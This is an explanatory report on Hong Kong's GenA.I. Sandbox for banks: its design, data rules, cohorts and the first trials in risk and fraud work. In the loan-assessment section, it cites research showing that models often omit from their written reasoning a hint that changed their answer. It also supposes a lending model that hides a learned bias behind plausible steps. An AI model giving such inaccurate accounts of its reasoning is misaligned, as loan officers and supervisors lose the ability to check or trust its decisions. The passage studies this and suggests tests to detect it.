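# The HKMA and Cyberport GenA.I. Sandbox: launch, design and first cohort

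## The launch and the choice of the first cohort

In the GenA.I. Sandbox, Hong Kong banks try out generative artificial intelligence, which produces new text, images or other material, and get feedback from their supervisor as they go. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) and Cyberport, a technology hub, launched it on 13 August 2024. The first cohort, which closed on 31 October 2025, had ten banks and 15 use cases, the HKMA's term for proposed applications of the technology.

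The HKMA is Hong Kong's "de facto central bank", according to Global Finance's *Hong Kong Bank Regulator Updates GenAI Guidelines*. It also licenses and supervises banks, as the law firm Osborne Clarke explains in its guide *Financial Services*. Its circulars go to "authorized institutions", the banks and deposit-taking companies it licenses. Cyberport is a business park and start-up incubator with over 2,000 member companies, by its own description at the launch (Cyberport, 2024). The Hong Kong government wholly owns the company that manages it. Cyberport also operates the supercomputing centre where the banks ran their trials.

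In a regulatory sandbox, firms try a new product on a limited scale under the regulator's observation before releasing it generally. The firm learns early what the regulator will object to, and the regulator sees the technology at work before writing rules for it. Arthur Yuen, the HKMA's deputy chief executive, told a banking conference on 23 May 2024 that a sandbox would open later that year. *HKMA to launch regulatory sandbox for GenAI solutions in banks this year*, by Daniel, reports that it would help the HKMA set rules for banks using generative AI. Yuen added that a supervisor has to accept that "sometimes bad things happen" and keep its response measured.

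The sandbox gave banks computing power and feedback. Some sandboxes elsewhere suspend certain rules for participating firms, but the terms of this one do not. Any bank that wanted to put its system into service afterwards still had to follow the usual procedures for adopting new technology.

### What the HKMA invited banks to build

When the HKMA opened applications in September 2024, it named several kinds of project: retrieval-augmented generation, model adaptation, fine-tuning existing models and training new ones. All of them build on large language models. Such a model turns the words of a request into lists of numbers, weighs each word against the others, and calculates which word is likely to come next. It adds a word and repeats the calculation. The HKMA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Services Space* (2024), a research paper published the month after the launch,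 adds that developers build in some randomness so that the answers vary.

That procedure includes no check on whether a sentence is true, which is why these models hallucinate. The HKMA defines hallucination broadly, to include output that is incomplete or irrelevant to the context as well as output that seems realistic but is factually wrong. This broad definition is more useful to a bank, because a chatbot that describes a loan correctly but leaves out the early repayment fee has still misled the customer.

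Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples from one task. A bank that wants help with fraud reports can train a model on its past investigation reports so that the model picks up their vocabulary and structure. But what the model learns is fixed at training, so if the bank later changes a product's terms, the model's answers will be out of date until someone retrains it.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds relevant passages to a model's input without changing the model itself. Software splits the bank's documents into short passages, converts each into numbers that represent its meaning, and stores them. When someone asks a question, the software finds the passages closest in meaning and gives them to the model along with the question. If the question is about the penalty for withdrawing a 12-month deposit early, the model can answer from the current terms and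 conditions and cite the paragraph. Chu (2025), in *Opening Remarks at GenA.I. Symposium*, compared this to giving a student a required reading list.

The search step in RAG adds delay, and a model without specialist training may misinterpret the passages it receives. The HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025), its public report on the first cohort, therefore recommends combining RAG with fine-tuning in many cases, using the fine-tuned model for reasoning and retrieval for facts.

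### The launch and its reasons

The HKMA announced the sandbox at FiNETech2, an event on AI in finance that it hosted with Cyberport and the FinTech Association of Hong Kong. Over 300 people from banking, securities, insurance and technology attended. In the launch statement (HKMA, 2024), Eddie Yue, the HKMA's chief executive, said banks should use the sandbox for risk management, anti-fraud efforts and customer experience. The HKMA later sorted the use cases under these three headings.

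In *Opening Remarks at FiNETech2 on “Building Secure A.I. Ecosystem”*, Carmen Chu (2024), the HKMA's executive director for banking supervision, said that banks faced two barriers to using generative AI. The "hard" barrier was the demand for computing capabilities, and the "soft" one was the need for supervisory guidance. The design of the sandbox follows directly from this diagnosis, with Cyberport addressing the hard barrier and the HKMA the soft one. Chu also wanted the HKMA to find vulnerabilities and develop guidance before banks deployed such systems widely.

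SARA, the HKMA's internal AI assistant, wrote part of Chu's speech, answering a question about whether generative AI would replace people in finance. Chu told the audience that the answer covered many of the core concepts but did not yet capture the nuances specific to the industry.

Chu gave no figures to support the diagnosis, but the research paper of September 2024 supplies some evidence. The HKMA surveyed 137 practitioners and interviewed 16 organisations, and reported that the main obstacles to wider use were regulatory compliance, operational deployment and the resources that generative AI consumes. Compliance corresponds to Chu's soft barrier, and resources correspond at least partly to the hard one. Operational deployment fits neither, because a bank has to connect a model to its existing systems and keep it running itself, and a few months' access to an outside supercomputer would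 not remove that work.

The organisations interviewed described 59 use cases, of which 47 were tools for their own staff, because they saw the risks of internal tools as easier to control. Most of the financial institutions were also unsure that generative AI could reliably give accurate answers directly to customers. A sandbox can help with that doubt, mainly by producing evidence about accuracy rather than by providing computing power or guidance.

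Institutions were interested in generative AI. In another HKMA survey that year, 39% of the institutions had adopted it or planned to, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2024).

### The guidance banks already had

Banks had been working under HKMA guidance on AI for almost five years by then. The HKMA's *High-level Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains 12 principles: one on governance, seven on design and development, and four on monitoring and maintenance. Under these principles, the board and senior management remain accountable for every AI-driven decision. Systems should be explainable to all relevant parties, with "no black-box excuse". Banks should validate a model before it goes live, preferably with an independent party involved, and keep audit logs to help investigate problems. They should also be able to suspend a system promptly and fall back on people or older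 processes.

The HKMA deliberately kept these principles general and let each bank apply them in proportion to the risk, because it feared that rigid requirements would hold back the technology. That choice partly explains the soft barrier. A bank in 2024 knew that its system needed an "appropriate" level of explainability, but it was much harder to know what level was appropriate for a language model with billions of parameters, whose reasoning its own developers cannot fully trace. Yuen made a similar point in the foreword to the September 2024 paper. He called the 2019 principles highly relevant but said that generative AI might need further practical guidance, which the sandbox would help to develop.

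Guidance for one part of the field arrived six days after the launch. The HKMA's *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a circular of 19 August, covers systems that deal with customers. It extends a separate set of consumer-protection principles from 2019, under the same four headings:

- **Governance and accountability.** Banks must define the scope of each system clearly and validate the model. In the early stage of deployment a person should keep control of the decision-making, so that the output is accurate and not misleading.
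- **Fairness.** The output should not put any group of customers at an unfair disadvantage. Early on, customers should be able to opt out of generative AI as far as practicable. Where a bank cannot offer that, it should give them a way to request a review.
- **Transparency and disclosure.** Banks should tell customers that they are using generative AI, what it is for and where its limits lie.
- **Data privacy and protection.** Banks must comply with Hong Kong's privacy law and pay due regard to the privacy commissioner's recommendations on AI.

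These requirements are more concrete than the 2019 principles, and they made a customer chatbot a bigger undertaking than an internal drafting tool. They still leave banks to decide which validation tests to run and what error rate to accept, and trials could help to answer those technical questions.

The HKMA published a framework called ART, for accountability, resilience and trust, on 15 October 2026, as the second cohort's technical tests were ending, according to the Chinese-language news report *香港金管局出台AI监管框架 推动银行业负责任运用AI* (卢, 2026).

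### The call for applications

Chu wrote to the chief executives of all authorized institutions on 20 September 2024. The letter, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (HKMA, 2024), invited them to apply by 15 November, eight weeks later. Technology companies could not apply alone. The HKMA encouraged banks to bring them in as partners, and Cyberport supplied a catalogue of fintech firms, language model providers and other suppliers to choose from.

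Applicants had to describe the high-level design of the system, the models it would use, a preliminary assessment of its risks and their technology partners. Banks that were admitted would send the HKMA regular progress updates and a final report. The HKMA promised to share good practices and to consider whether banks needed more supervisory guidance. Admission was not an endorsement of the product.

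The HKMA's *Arrangement for Generative A.I. Sandbox*, an annex to the letter, lists four factors for ranking the proposals:

- **Level of innovation:** how far the proposal introduces new ideas, methods or models that could create digital opportunities.
- **Complexity:** the technical sophistication of the solution.
- **Expected contribution to the industry:** whether it addresses a problem that many banks share, or produces something that other institutions could copy and scale up.
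- **Fair use:** whether the design is fair, responsible and ethical, "avoiding harm to others or misuse of computing power".

The HKMA attached no weights to these factors. Complexity is a curious thing for a banking supervisor to reward, since complex systems are usually harder to validate and explain. It makes more sense if the HKMA meant to use the sandbox to learn about difficult cases.

In its 2025 report, the HKMA worded the fair-use factor differently, as using "the pooled computing power in a fair, responsible, and efficient manner". It had replaced "ethical" with "efficient" and dropped the reference to harming others. The later version reads like a rule for sharing limited computing power, and the factor may well have worked that way in practice, but applicants in 2024 had to address the broader version.

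The annex's general principles include another preference, which may have mattered as much as any of the four. The HKMA called the level of AI-specific risk mitigation "a key factor in the project selection". It would rank projects that tested a wide range of ways to reduce the risks of generative AI above simpler or commonly adopted applications, because the common ones "may offer less learning or impact".

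The reasoning is sound given what the HKMA wanted from the exercise. Suppose one bank proposes a tool that summarises meetings, and another proposes a customer chatbot and plans to use it to compare several ways of catching false answers. Although the summariser may well save its bank more money, plenty of firms already have one, and a trial would teach the HKMA little that it could pass on. The chatbot trial could show which safeguards work, and every other bank could use the result even if it didn't want the chatbot.

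This selection process produced a first cohort of ambitious projects from banks willing to put effort into safeguards, so its results are weak evidence of how generative AI performs in an ordinary bank that buys an ordinary product.

### The selection of 19 December 2024

Banks sent in over 40 proposals. On 19 December 2024 the HKMA announced that it had accepted 15 use cases from 10 banks and four technology partners. At most a little over a third of the proposals succeeded, and some banks must have had more than one accepted.

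A committee of academics and staff from the HKMA and Cyberport ranked the proposals. Yuen thanked three professors for their advice: Chan Chun-kwong, who directs the financial technology programme at the Chinese University of Hong Kong; Tam Kar-yan, a vice president of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and a professor of information systems; and Yiu Siu-ming, of the School of Computing and Data Science at the University of Hong Kong. The announcement did not name the committee's other members.

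The HKMA's *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox and examples of proposed use cases*, a one-page annex to the announcement, lists these banks:

- Bank of China (Hong Kong)
- China CITIC Bank International
- China Construction Bank (Asia)
- Citibank (Hong Kong)
- Dah Sing Bank
- Hang Seng Bank
- Hongkong and Shanghai Banking Corporation (HSBC)
- Livi Bank
- Societe Generale
- Standard Chartered Bank (Hong Kong)

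The four technology partners were Aereve, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and FORMS HK. The annex also lists seven example use cases, grouped by the sandbox's three aims.

| Theme | Published examples |
|---|---|
| Risk management | AI-assisted approval of financing; AI-powered suspicious transaction reports; enhanced Know Your Customer checks with unstructured data |
| Anti-fraud measures | Intelligent assistant for fraud investigators; protection against fraudulent account openings |
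| Customer experience | AI adviser for financial knowledge and updates; banking chatbot with AI-enhanced interactivity |

The suspicious transaction reports in the risk management entries are reports that banks file with the authorities when they suspect money laundering or another crime. Know Your Customer checks establish who a customer is and what risks the customer carries. "Unstructured data" means material such as letters, news articles and scanned documents, which is not organised into database fields and which older software handles badly.

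The annex omits eight of the 15 use cases and does not match the partners to the banks. A reader in December 2024 could not have told which bank was building the fraud assistant or how many banks Baidu was working with. The 2025 report repeats the same seven examples in its appendix, but it also links to fact sheets for nine of the 10 banks, all except Societe Generale, which fill much of the gap. For instance, Citibank's fact sheet is on Aereve's website, which shows that the two were paired. The participants prepared the fact sheets, and the HKMA notes that the statements in them do not necessarily represent its views.

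### The timetable

Under the September 2024 call, projects were to start within a month of the announcement, "tentatively in December", and finish within six months, with extensions possible case by case. When the HKMA announced the cohort on 19 December, it planned to bring banks onto the computing platform gradually and run the trials from early 2025 to mid-2025.

The first cohort began in early 2025, roughly in line with that revised plan, and officially ended on 31 October 2025, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox*, a letter to the banks (Chu, 2025). That was more than ten months after the selection and some months after the mid-2025 date for the end of the trials.

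The October date refers to a public event, the GenA.I. Symposium, where over 500 people from banking, insurance and technology saw the banks' demonstrations and the HKMA (2025) presented its report on the cohort. Individual banks may have finished their technical work well before then, so the date does not show that the trials ran late. At the symposium, Chu said that the first cohort had "officially graduated" and welcomed the second, which had three times as many technology partners.

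## Computing power, data rules and supervisory feedback

A bank in the sandbox received free computing power from Cyberport and comments from HKMA staff while it was building its system. In return, it supplied the people and data, and told the HKMA what it had learned.

### Free use of the Supercomputing Centre

Banks ran their trials on a dedicated platform in Cyberport's Artificial Intelligence Supercomputing Centre. The centre gives them access to graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. Language models depend on them because producing a single word can take billions of multiplications.

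In the HKMA's *Transformation of Hong Kong’s Banking Sector under “Fintech 2025”* (2025), Eddie Yue explained that access is free because checking a system's accuracy, explainability, consistency and security takes a lot of processing, and banks want to do it before committing any investment. For example, a bank that put 1,000 test questions to each of four versions of a chatbot, repeating each question five times because the answers vary, would have to generate 20,000 answers before any customer used it.

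Once the bank has chosen a version, it needs fewer chips, and hardware bought for the tests would sit idle. Shared capacity suits this kind of short, heavy use. But a bank could also rent chips from a commercial cloud provider, so the sandbox probably saves it the cost of renting chips rather than the cost of a data centre. That is presumably a small sum for a bank the size of HSBC, and the supervisor's comments may have been a stronger reason to join.

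The *Joint Circular on the Expansion of Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2026) has the clearest terms on cost. The HKMA issued it for the sandbox's expansion, GenA.I. Sandbox++, with three other regulators: the Insurance Authority, the Securities and Futures Commission, and the supervisor of Hong Kong's compulsory pension savings, the Mandatory Provident Fund Schemes Authority. Participation is free, but institutions pay their own staff and any fees to technology partners. The 2024 arrangements do not offer to cover those costs either.

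In its report on the first cohort, the HKMA observed that preparing datasets often took as much time and money as fine-tuning the model, or more. A bank has to find, clean and label the records and check that they represent its customers fairly, and GPUs help little with that work. Banks with small data teams therefore got less out of the free computing power than banks with large ones.

The four regulators also want trials to be exploratory and time-bound, and they rule out "large-scale or production-grade deployment". A bank can therefore learn whether its chatbot answers correctly, but not how much it would cost to run for a million customers or whether it would slow down when thousands of them write at once. The published terms do not include the number of GPUs or hours each participant gets, so outsiders cannot calculate the value of the subsidy.

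### What data the banks could use

The HKMA's 2024 arrangements included data minimisation, which means using no more personal data than a task requires, as a general principle. The HKMA also "strongly encouraged" banks to disguise sensitive details in their training data. It wanted banks to train and test their models under realistic conditions too, which conflicts to some extent with disguising the data, because the details that identify a customer are often the ones that make a record realistic.

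Some projects could avoid using customer records. One first-cohort bank ran a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, over its own public website and turned the result into a searchable knowledge base. A chatbot that answers questions about products may need nothing more. A fraud detection system needs customer records, and the banks used several methods to disguise them.

**Masking** hides identifying details. For example, a transfer from Chan Tai Man becomes a transfer from "[NAME]". This is simple, but if the same placeholder replaces every name, the model can no longer determine whether two transfers came from the same person.

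**Pseudonymisation** replaces real details with invented but plausible ones, such as a name drawn at random from a list. The letter given to the model then still reads like a real one but does not identify its writer.

**Tokenisation** replaces a sensitive item with a meaningless code, called a token. (The word has another meaning in AI, where tokens are the pieces of text that a language model processes.) In the HKMA's example, the account number ACC-123456 becomes TKN-7Z8X9Y. The process works like this:

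1. Software finds the account number in the bank's records and generates a random code for it.
2. It stores the number and the code together in a "token vault", a secure database separate from the training data.
3. It puts the code in place of the number throughout the dataset, using the same code each time.
4. The bank trains the model on the altered records only.

Suppose the account receives HK$90,000 on a Monday and sends out nine transfers of HK$9,900 on the Tuesday. The model receives these transactions under the token TKN-7Z8X9Y, without the account number, so it cannot reveal that number. It can still learn that a large deposit followed by a burst of smaller payments is a warning sign. If it later flags the token, an investigator with access to the vault can look up the real account.

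However, tokenisation leaves the transactions visible. Someone who knows that a neighbour received exactly HK$90,000 on that Monday could still recognise the account. A bank therefore has to protect tokenised records too, although they are safer than the originals.

**Synthetic data** goes furthest because it contains no actual customer information. A generative model produces artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns of the real ones. But the records include only the patterns the model has learned, so they may leave out a rare type of fraud.

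This matters most in testing. The first-cohort banks typically used 70% to 80% of their data for training and 10% to 20% for comparing versions during development, and held back about 10% for a final test. If the final 10% is synthetic too, a high score shows that the model works well on synthetic customer records, but not necessarily on real ones. A bank would learn more by testing on real records with the identities disguised, though this would protect customers' privacy less.

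In 2026 the four regulators slightly relaxed their emphasis on realistic data. Participants in Sandbox++ may use public, anonymised or synthetic data where appropriate, with a focus on validating workflows, methods and risk controls. That is reasonable for an early trial, but it makes the accuracy figures harder to apply to a bank's real customers.

The HKMA promised a secure mechanism for transferring the data to Cyberport and accessing it, but still expected each bank to review the security itself and add controls where necessary, such as encryption and limits on who may open the files. The published terms do not describe the mechanism or cover what happens to a bank's data and its fine-tuned model when the trial ends. The model is as much a concern as the data, because language models can memorise and repeat pieces of their training material.

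### Feedback during the trials

The HKMA promised banks "early targeted supervisory feedback", and according to its report on the first cohort, they also received technical guidance. Under the 2026 circular, each regulator guides the institutions it supervises, and Cyberport provides technical support.

The promised supervisory feedback is valuable mainly because it comes early. Suppose a bank is building a tool that drafts loan assessments, and in the second month a supervisor asks how a loan officer could trace a figure in the draft back to the borrower's accounts. The bank can add links to the source documents in a few days. If the supervisor asks only after the tool is finished, the bank may have to redesign it.

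The HKMA has required progress updates and a final report from the start. The 2026 terms also oblige participants to assign enough staff to the project and share what they have learned at events. The final report must cover the trial's results and lessons. The regulators can change the requirements during a trial. The first cohort's trials were limited to six months, but trials now usually last six to eight months, counted from the announcement of the selection and including preparation and the writing of the final report.

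The HKMA also benefits from this exchange. According to the Digital Policy Office's *Empowering Digital Transformation through the GenA.I. Sandbox*, a government article based on material from the HKMA, the trials give supervisors a more timely understanding of AI risks that could threaten the wider financial system. A single bank may be unable to see such risks. For instance, if six banks build on the same language model, a flaw in it could affect them all in the same week, and only someone who sees all six projects is likely to notice the shared risk.

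The HKMA has not disclosed what feedback it gave any one bank, how often its staff met the project teams, or whether their comments led a bank to change or abandon a design. Its public report generally attributes techniques to "a bank" or "some banks". This discretion has a good reason, since banks will be more open about failures if they do not expect to read about them later. Without these details, however, outsiders can judge the banks' techniques but not whether the HKMA's advice improved them.

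### No exemption from the rules

Unlike the GenA.I. Sandbox, the HKMA's older Fintech Supervisory Sandbox lets a bank try out a new product with a limited number of customers without first meeting all of the HKMA's usual supervisory requirements. Version 3.0 of that scheme, which opened in November 2021, and the 3.1 pilot that followed it added funding support for fintech projects. The HKMA reported that the two had approved 18 projects by October 2025.

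The GenA.I. arrangements contain no such relaxation. Banks probably had less need of one because they were testing in a closed environment at Cyberport rather than offering a live service. After a successful trial, a bank must still follow the usual procedures for deployment, and the terms do not commit the HKMA to any favourable comment its staff made during the trial.

After leaving the sandbox, the bank can use its test results as evidence in the validation that the HKMA's 2019 principles require, provided that the system it deploys is close to the one it tested. If the bank switches to a different model or connects the system to live customer records, it will have to repeat at least some of the testing.

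### The second cohort and Sandbox++

The scheme has grown with each round:

| | First cohort | Second cohort | First Sandbox++ cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 19 December 2024 | 15 October 2025 | 27 August 2026 |
| Proposals | over 40 | over 60 | nearly 100 |
| Use cases selected | 15 | 27 | 36 |
| Institutions | 10 banks | 20 banks | 30 financial institutions |
| Technology partners | 4 | 14 | 27 |

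The HKMA made its safety rules firmer for the second cohort. In the first cohort, good safeguards helped a proposal in the ranking. Under the HKMA's *Arrangement for the Second Cohort of Generative A.I. Sandbox*, every use case "should incorporate a component of A.I. risk management and safety", such as detecting bias, making outputs explainable and monitoring them. The HKMA only "recommended" that banks build a robust validation of safety into their trials.

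Many of the new safeguards were AI systems. When the HKMA (2025) announced the second cohort, it called this approach "A.I. vs. A.I." and gave the example of one model checking the quality of another's output. Several banks also planned to test their own defences with deepfakes, which are AI-generated fake images, video or audio of real people.

Automated checking can cover every answer, which human reviewers rarely can. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. A checking model that catches 80% of the errors would leave 10 undetected. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 950 correct answers, it raises about 48 false alarms. Staff would then have to review 88 answers instead of 1,000, though more than half of the 88 would be correct. The 80% is an assumption, and the real figure may be far lower if both models learned from similar data and make the same mistakes, so a bank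 has to measure the checker's accuracy as carefully as the chatbot's.

The second cohort's trials began in early 2026, and by mid-October the technical tests had finished with positive results, according to the HKMA. 卢 reports that more than 60% of the use cases explored agentic AI, which plans a task and carries out the steps itself within limits that people set. HSBC said it had tested two uses in the sandbox, one that turns text into sign language for customers with hearing loss and one that detects deepfake photos and altered identity documents.

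The four regulators announced Sandbox++ on 5 March 2026, while those trials were under way. It is open to banks, insurers and insurance brokers, securities firms, pension trustees and intermediaries, and prepaid payment companies. Applications closed on 30 June. The regulators also run workshops, called the Sandbox Collaboratory, where institutions meet technology firms and build quick prototypes before applying for a full trial. The HKMA used the same format for the second cohort.

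The first Sandbox++ cohort focuses on agentic AI. The HKMA's *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++* lists customer onboarding, payments, insurance claims and customer interactions among the processes that participants will test from start to finish. If a drafting tool invents a figure, an employee may catch it on screen, but an agent handling a claim could pay out on that figure before anyone has read it. The participants therefore plan to test AI that oversees other AI systems as they work, checking their actions as well as their text. The regulators expected the technical trials to start later in 2026.

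### The guidance that followed

The HKMA kept its promise to share good practices by publishing a report on the first cohort. The accompanying circular (HKMA, 2025) encouraged all banks to use the report, which covers the process from preparing data to monitoring a system in service. At the symposium on the same day, the HKMA also presented a pilot chatbot, developed with Amazon Web Services, that answers questions about the sandbox's lessons. The chatbot is "knowledge-bound", meaning that it works from a fixed body of material, and the HKMA built it partly to test whether that restriction reduces hallucination.

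The ART framework of October 2026 is closer to the further guidance the HKMA had said it would consider. Compliance Week's *Hong Kong regulator sets accountability, resilience, trust rules for bank AI* (2026) calls it a set of rules in the headline and a framework in the summary. Arthur Yuen said it gives banks a clear basis for developing and deploying AI responsibly. Yuen said banks should combine innovation with clear responsibilities, resilient operations and effective human oversight, and described the move from generative to agentic AI as an important new stage.

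The framework is probably connected with the sandbox, but this is unconfirmed. The HKMA published it alongside the news that the second cohort had finished its tests, and both the framework and the tests deal heavily with agentic systems. But 卢 reports no statement by the HKMA that the trials shaped the framework. Its three aims also largely restate what the HKMA had asked of banks since 2019, including accountable boards and systems that staff could suspend, though the emphasis on agents is newer.

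The industry seems to have received the HKMA's approach well. *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* (Lai, 2026) reported in late November that firms welcomed the HKMA's latest paper but that smaller banks could find model governance difficult. Governance here means deciding who approves each model, who tests it independently and who monitors it in use. The sandbox's free GPUs do not help with this because the shortage is of qualified staff.

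Yue said at the close of the sandbox's first cohort that its insights had "guided the initiation" of Project Noor. In that project, the HKMA is developing a toolkit for explainable AI with other regulators and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. Explainability tools are meant to show which inputs led a model to its output. If a model rates a borrower as high risk, such a tool might show that the rating depended mostly on two late payments. That helps a loan officer challenge the rating, although a model's output can be wrong even when the explanation is clear.

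香港中通社's *香港金管局參與開發AI工具包 料明年推出* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Yue was describing a broader purpose, a toolkit to help banks and supervisors assess whether a particular use of AI is reliable. Yue was speaking in a panel discussion at a banking association's lunch. The article does not name Noor, but the Bank for International Settlements' innovation arm is again a partner, along with Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and the Saudi Central Bank. Yue expected the partners to test a prototype in the last quarter of 2026 and hoped to offer the toolkit to banks in early 2027.

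## Trials in risk management and anti-fraud work

In its report on the first cohort, the HKMA described four trials in risk management and anti-fraud work without naming the banks. The models drafted suspicious transaction reports, matched customer information, assessed small-business loans and extracted facts from fraud files. The HKMA published test scores only for the suspicious transaction reports. These scores measure how closely a draft's wording matches an expert's, not whether its facts are right.

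### Drafting suspicious transaction reports

One bank tested whether Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, could write the narrative in a suspicious transaction report. The narrative covers who the customer is, how the money moved and why that looks suspicious. The model has 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Alibaba publishes them, so a bank can train the model further itself.

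The bank worked in three cycles:

1. It used the model as it came. The drafts had some of the structure of manual reports, but the language was imprecise, and the bank did not score them because the quality was too low.
2. It improved the prompt, meaning the instructions it gave the model, and included a few examples. Tone and terminology became more consistent, but the precision of the language and the formatting were still inadequate. The drafts scored below 0.02 on both BLEU and ROUGE, two measures that run from 0 to 1.
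3. It fine-tuned the model on 1,000 narratives with notes on fund flows, behaviour patterns and risks. Both scores rose above 0.86, which the HKMA called "excellent performance".

BLEU and ROUGE both compare a draft with a reference text, in this case a report by an expert. BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy) comes from machine translation. Software lists every run of one, two, three and four words in the draft and calculates what share of each also appears in the reference. If p1 to p4 are those four shares, then:

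BLEU = B × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

B is 1 unless the draft is shorter than the reference, in which case B is below 1 and lowers the score. ROUGE (recall-oriented understudy for gisting evaluation) instead measures the share of the reference's words, or runs of words, that the draft reproduces.

Suppose an investigator wrote: "On 3 March the customer received HK$80,000 from an unrelated company and transferred it the same day to nine newly opened personal accounts." The model's draft is identical except that the amount is HK$800,000. If the software counts the amount as one word, the draft matches 22 of the 23 words, 20 of the 22 word pairs, 18 of the 21 three-word sequences and 16 of the 20 four-word sequences. The BLEU score is 0.88 and the single-word ROUGE score is 0.96. Both are above the 0.86 mark, although the draft overstates the payment tenfold.

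A draft that gets the amount right can also score badly. Another draft might read, "An unconnected firm paid HK$80,000 into the account on 3 March, and within hours the money had gone to nine new accounts." It shares no run of four words with the reference, so its basic BLEU score is zero.

The rise from 0.02 to 0.86 therefore shows that the model learned how this bank words and lays out its reports. This is useful because an investigator can finish a report faster when the draft is already in the house style. The rise does not show that the amounts, dates and names were correct.

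Both scores are also rather extreme. Almost any two English texts share words such as "the" and "of", so even a bad draft would be unlikely to get a single-word ROUGE score below 0.02. The bank may have counted longer runs of words, or the formatting problems may have distorted the comparison. Two investigators writing up the same case independently would rarely reach 0.86, so the bank's reports may follow a strict template, or the test cases may have closely resembled the training ones. The HKMA did not publish the number of test reports, how the bank chose them or which version of ROUGE it used.

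A more useful test would check each draft fact by fact. The good reports in the HKMA's slides *Feedback on Suspicious Transaction Reports and Money Laundering Trend* (2026) clearly identify what is suspicious, such as the pattern of fund movements or the customer's background. A bank's investigators could record whether each draft names the right indicator, gets every amount right and contains nothing invented. This takes far more staff time than running BLEU, which is probably why banks use BLEU, but a compliance department would learn more from 50 drafts checked this way than from the published scores.

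### Matching customer information

Another bank used a model in its anti-money-laundering and Know Your Customer checks. When a search on a customer turns up, say, a news article about a fraud conviction, someone has to work out whether the article is about that customer or a stranger with the same name. The model sorted such matches under three labels:

- **Relevant:** the information is about the same person or company.
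- **Irrelevant:** it is about a different one.
- **Not sure:** there is too little information to decide.

Screening clients by name is harder in Hong Kong than in many places because different Chinese names can share one spelling in the Latin alphabet. Citibank Hong Kong and Aereve had worked on screening clients with Chinese names before the cohort began. Regulation Asia's *Citibank HK & Aereve Jointly Awarded Banking Industry Collaboration of the Year* (2024) reports that they won an industry award for this work in November 2024 and that their system reduced missed matches.

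The sandbox model had low precision on the "not sure" label, meaning that many of the matches it gave that label were not truly ambiguous. The HKMA attributed the problem to a shortage of ambiguous examples in the training data. It did not publish precision figures for any of the three labels.

The bank addressed this by setting an uncertainty threshold. A classifier can give a probability for each label. Suppose it gives "relevant" 55%, "irrelevant" 40% and "not sure" 5%, and the threshold is 80%. No label reaches 80%, so the case goes to a compliance expert. The bank then used the experts' decisions to refine the model.

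This design is sensible because it no longer depends on the model's weakest label, but it does depend on accurate probabilities. The bank has to check that about 90% of the matches to which the model gives 90% turn out to be right. The model can also rate a true match "irrelevant" at 95%, in which case the case never reaches an expert and the bank may unknowingly keep a convicted fraudster as a customer.

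The feedback loop does not correct such errors either, because the experts see only the cases where the model had low confidence. A bank could fix this with little extra work by also sending them a random sample of the high-confidence cases. The HKMA said the threshold was meant to reduce false positives, which here mostly waste staff time. Missed matches matter more for a bank's legal exposure, and the HKMA reported nothing about them.

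In Sandbox++, Hang Seng Bank will test a system that verifies information about companies opening accounts, looks for early warning signs and writes a summary for staff to review, according to *恒生兩個用例入選金管局GenA.I.沙盒++*, a Chinese-language news report in 信報財經新聞. A person will make the final decision.

### Assessing small-business loans

A third bank fine-tuned a model to assess whether a small or medium-sized business qualified for a loan. Its prompts required the model to write out its reasoning along with the decision, a technique called chain of thought. The HKMA gave an illustrative example with four steps:

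1. The applicant's average revenue over three years is HK$15 million, above the minimum of HK$10 million.
2. Its debt coverage ratio, which compares income with the debt payments due, is 1.4, above the minimum of 1.2.
3. The transaction history contains no red flags.
4. The application therefore meets all the key criteria for approval.

The HKMA reported that the written steps let loan officers quickly check the model's reasoning and escalate cases where it was flawed. It did not report how often the model's decisions were right or how many flawed ones the officers caught.

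An officer can check the first two steps within minutes against the accounts and the bank's lending policy. But ordinary software can compare 15 with 10 without mistakes. The language model is more useful for the third step, which may involve reading a long and untidy record, but this step is also the hardest to check. A result of "no red flags" does not show what the model looked for, so the officer can confirm it only by going through the transactions again.

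The written steps may also not be what produced the decision. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions and added hints pointing to one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently influenced by the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%.

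Both models came out in early 2025, when the first cohort was starting work. They were answering exam questions rather than assessing loans, so the percentages do not apply to the bank's model, but the same thing could easily happen in lending. A model that has learned from past decisions might mark down restaurants because the bank used to refuse them, and still produce four steps about revenue and debt that an officer would check and find nothing wrong with.

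A bank can test for this without relying on the model's explanation. It can lower the debt coverage ratio in the application above from 1.4 to 1.1, keep everything else the same and run the model again. If the model still approves the loan, the decision did not depend on the ratio in the way the second step implies. The bank can then change something that should make no difference, such as the owner's name, and see whether the decision changes. The HKMA described no such test for the loan model, but it acknowledged that fully understanding how such models work internally would take longer-term research.

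### Extracting the facts of a fraud case

The fourth trial concerned fraud investigation reports. The bank separated extracting data from the source material from generating a report with that data, and used the language model mainly for extraction. According to the HKMA, developers train language models specifically on extraction, so the output is more consistent. The bank also expected fine-tuning to make extraction more accurate and the reports therefore more reliable.

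Separating extraction from writing avoids much of the trouble with BLEU and ROUGE. When the model fills in a field labelled "amount", the figure is either right or wrong, so the bank can count the errors. If a finished report contains a mistake, staff can also tell whether it came from the extraction or the writing. Once the fields are correct, a plain template may be enough to turn them into a report. The HKMA similarly concluded that not every task in an application warrants generative AI.

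One first-cohort bank traced hallucinations in a data extraction task to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and handles new ones badly. The bank had too few examples, so it added artificial variations of the transactions to its fraud alerts and records. The HKMA did not say whether this was the same bank or how far the error rate fell.

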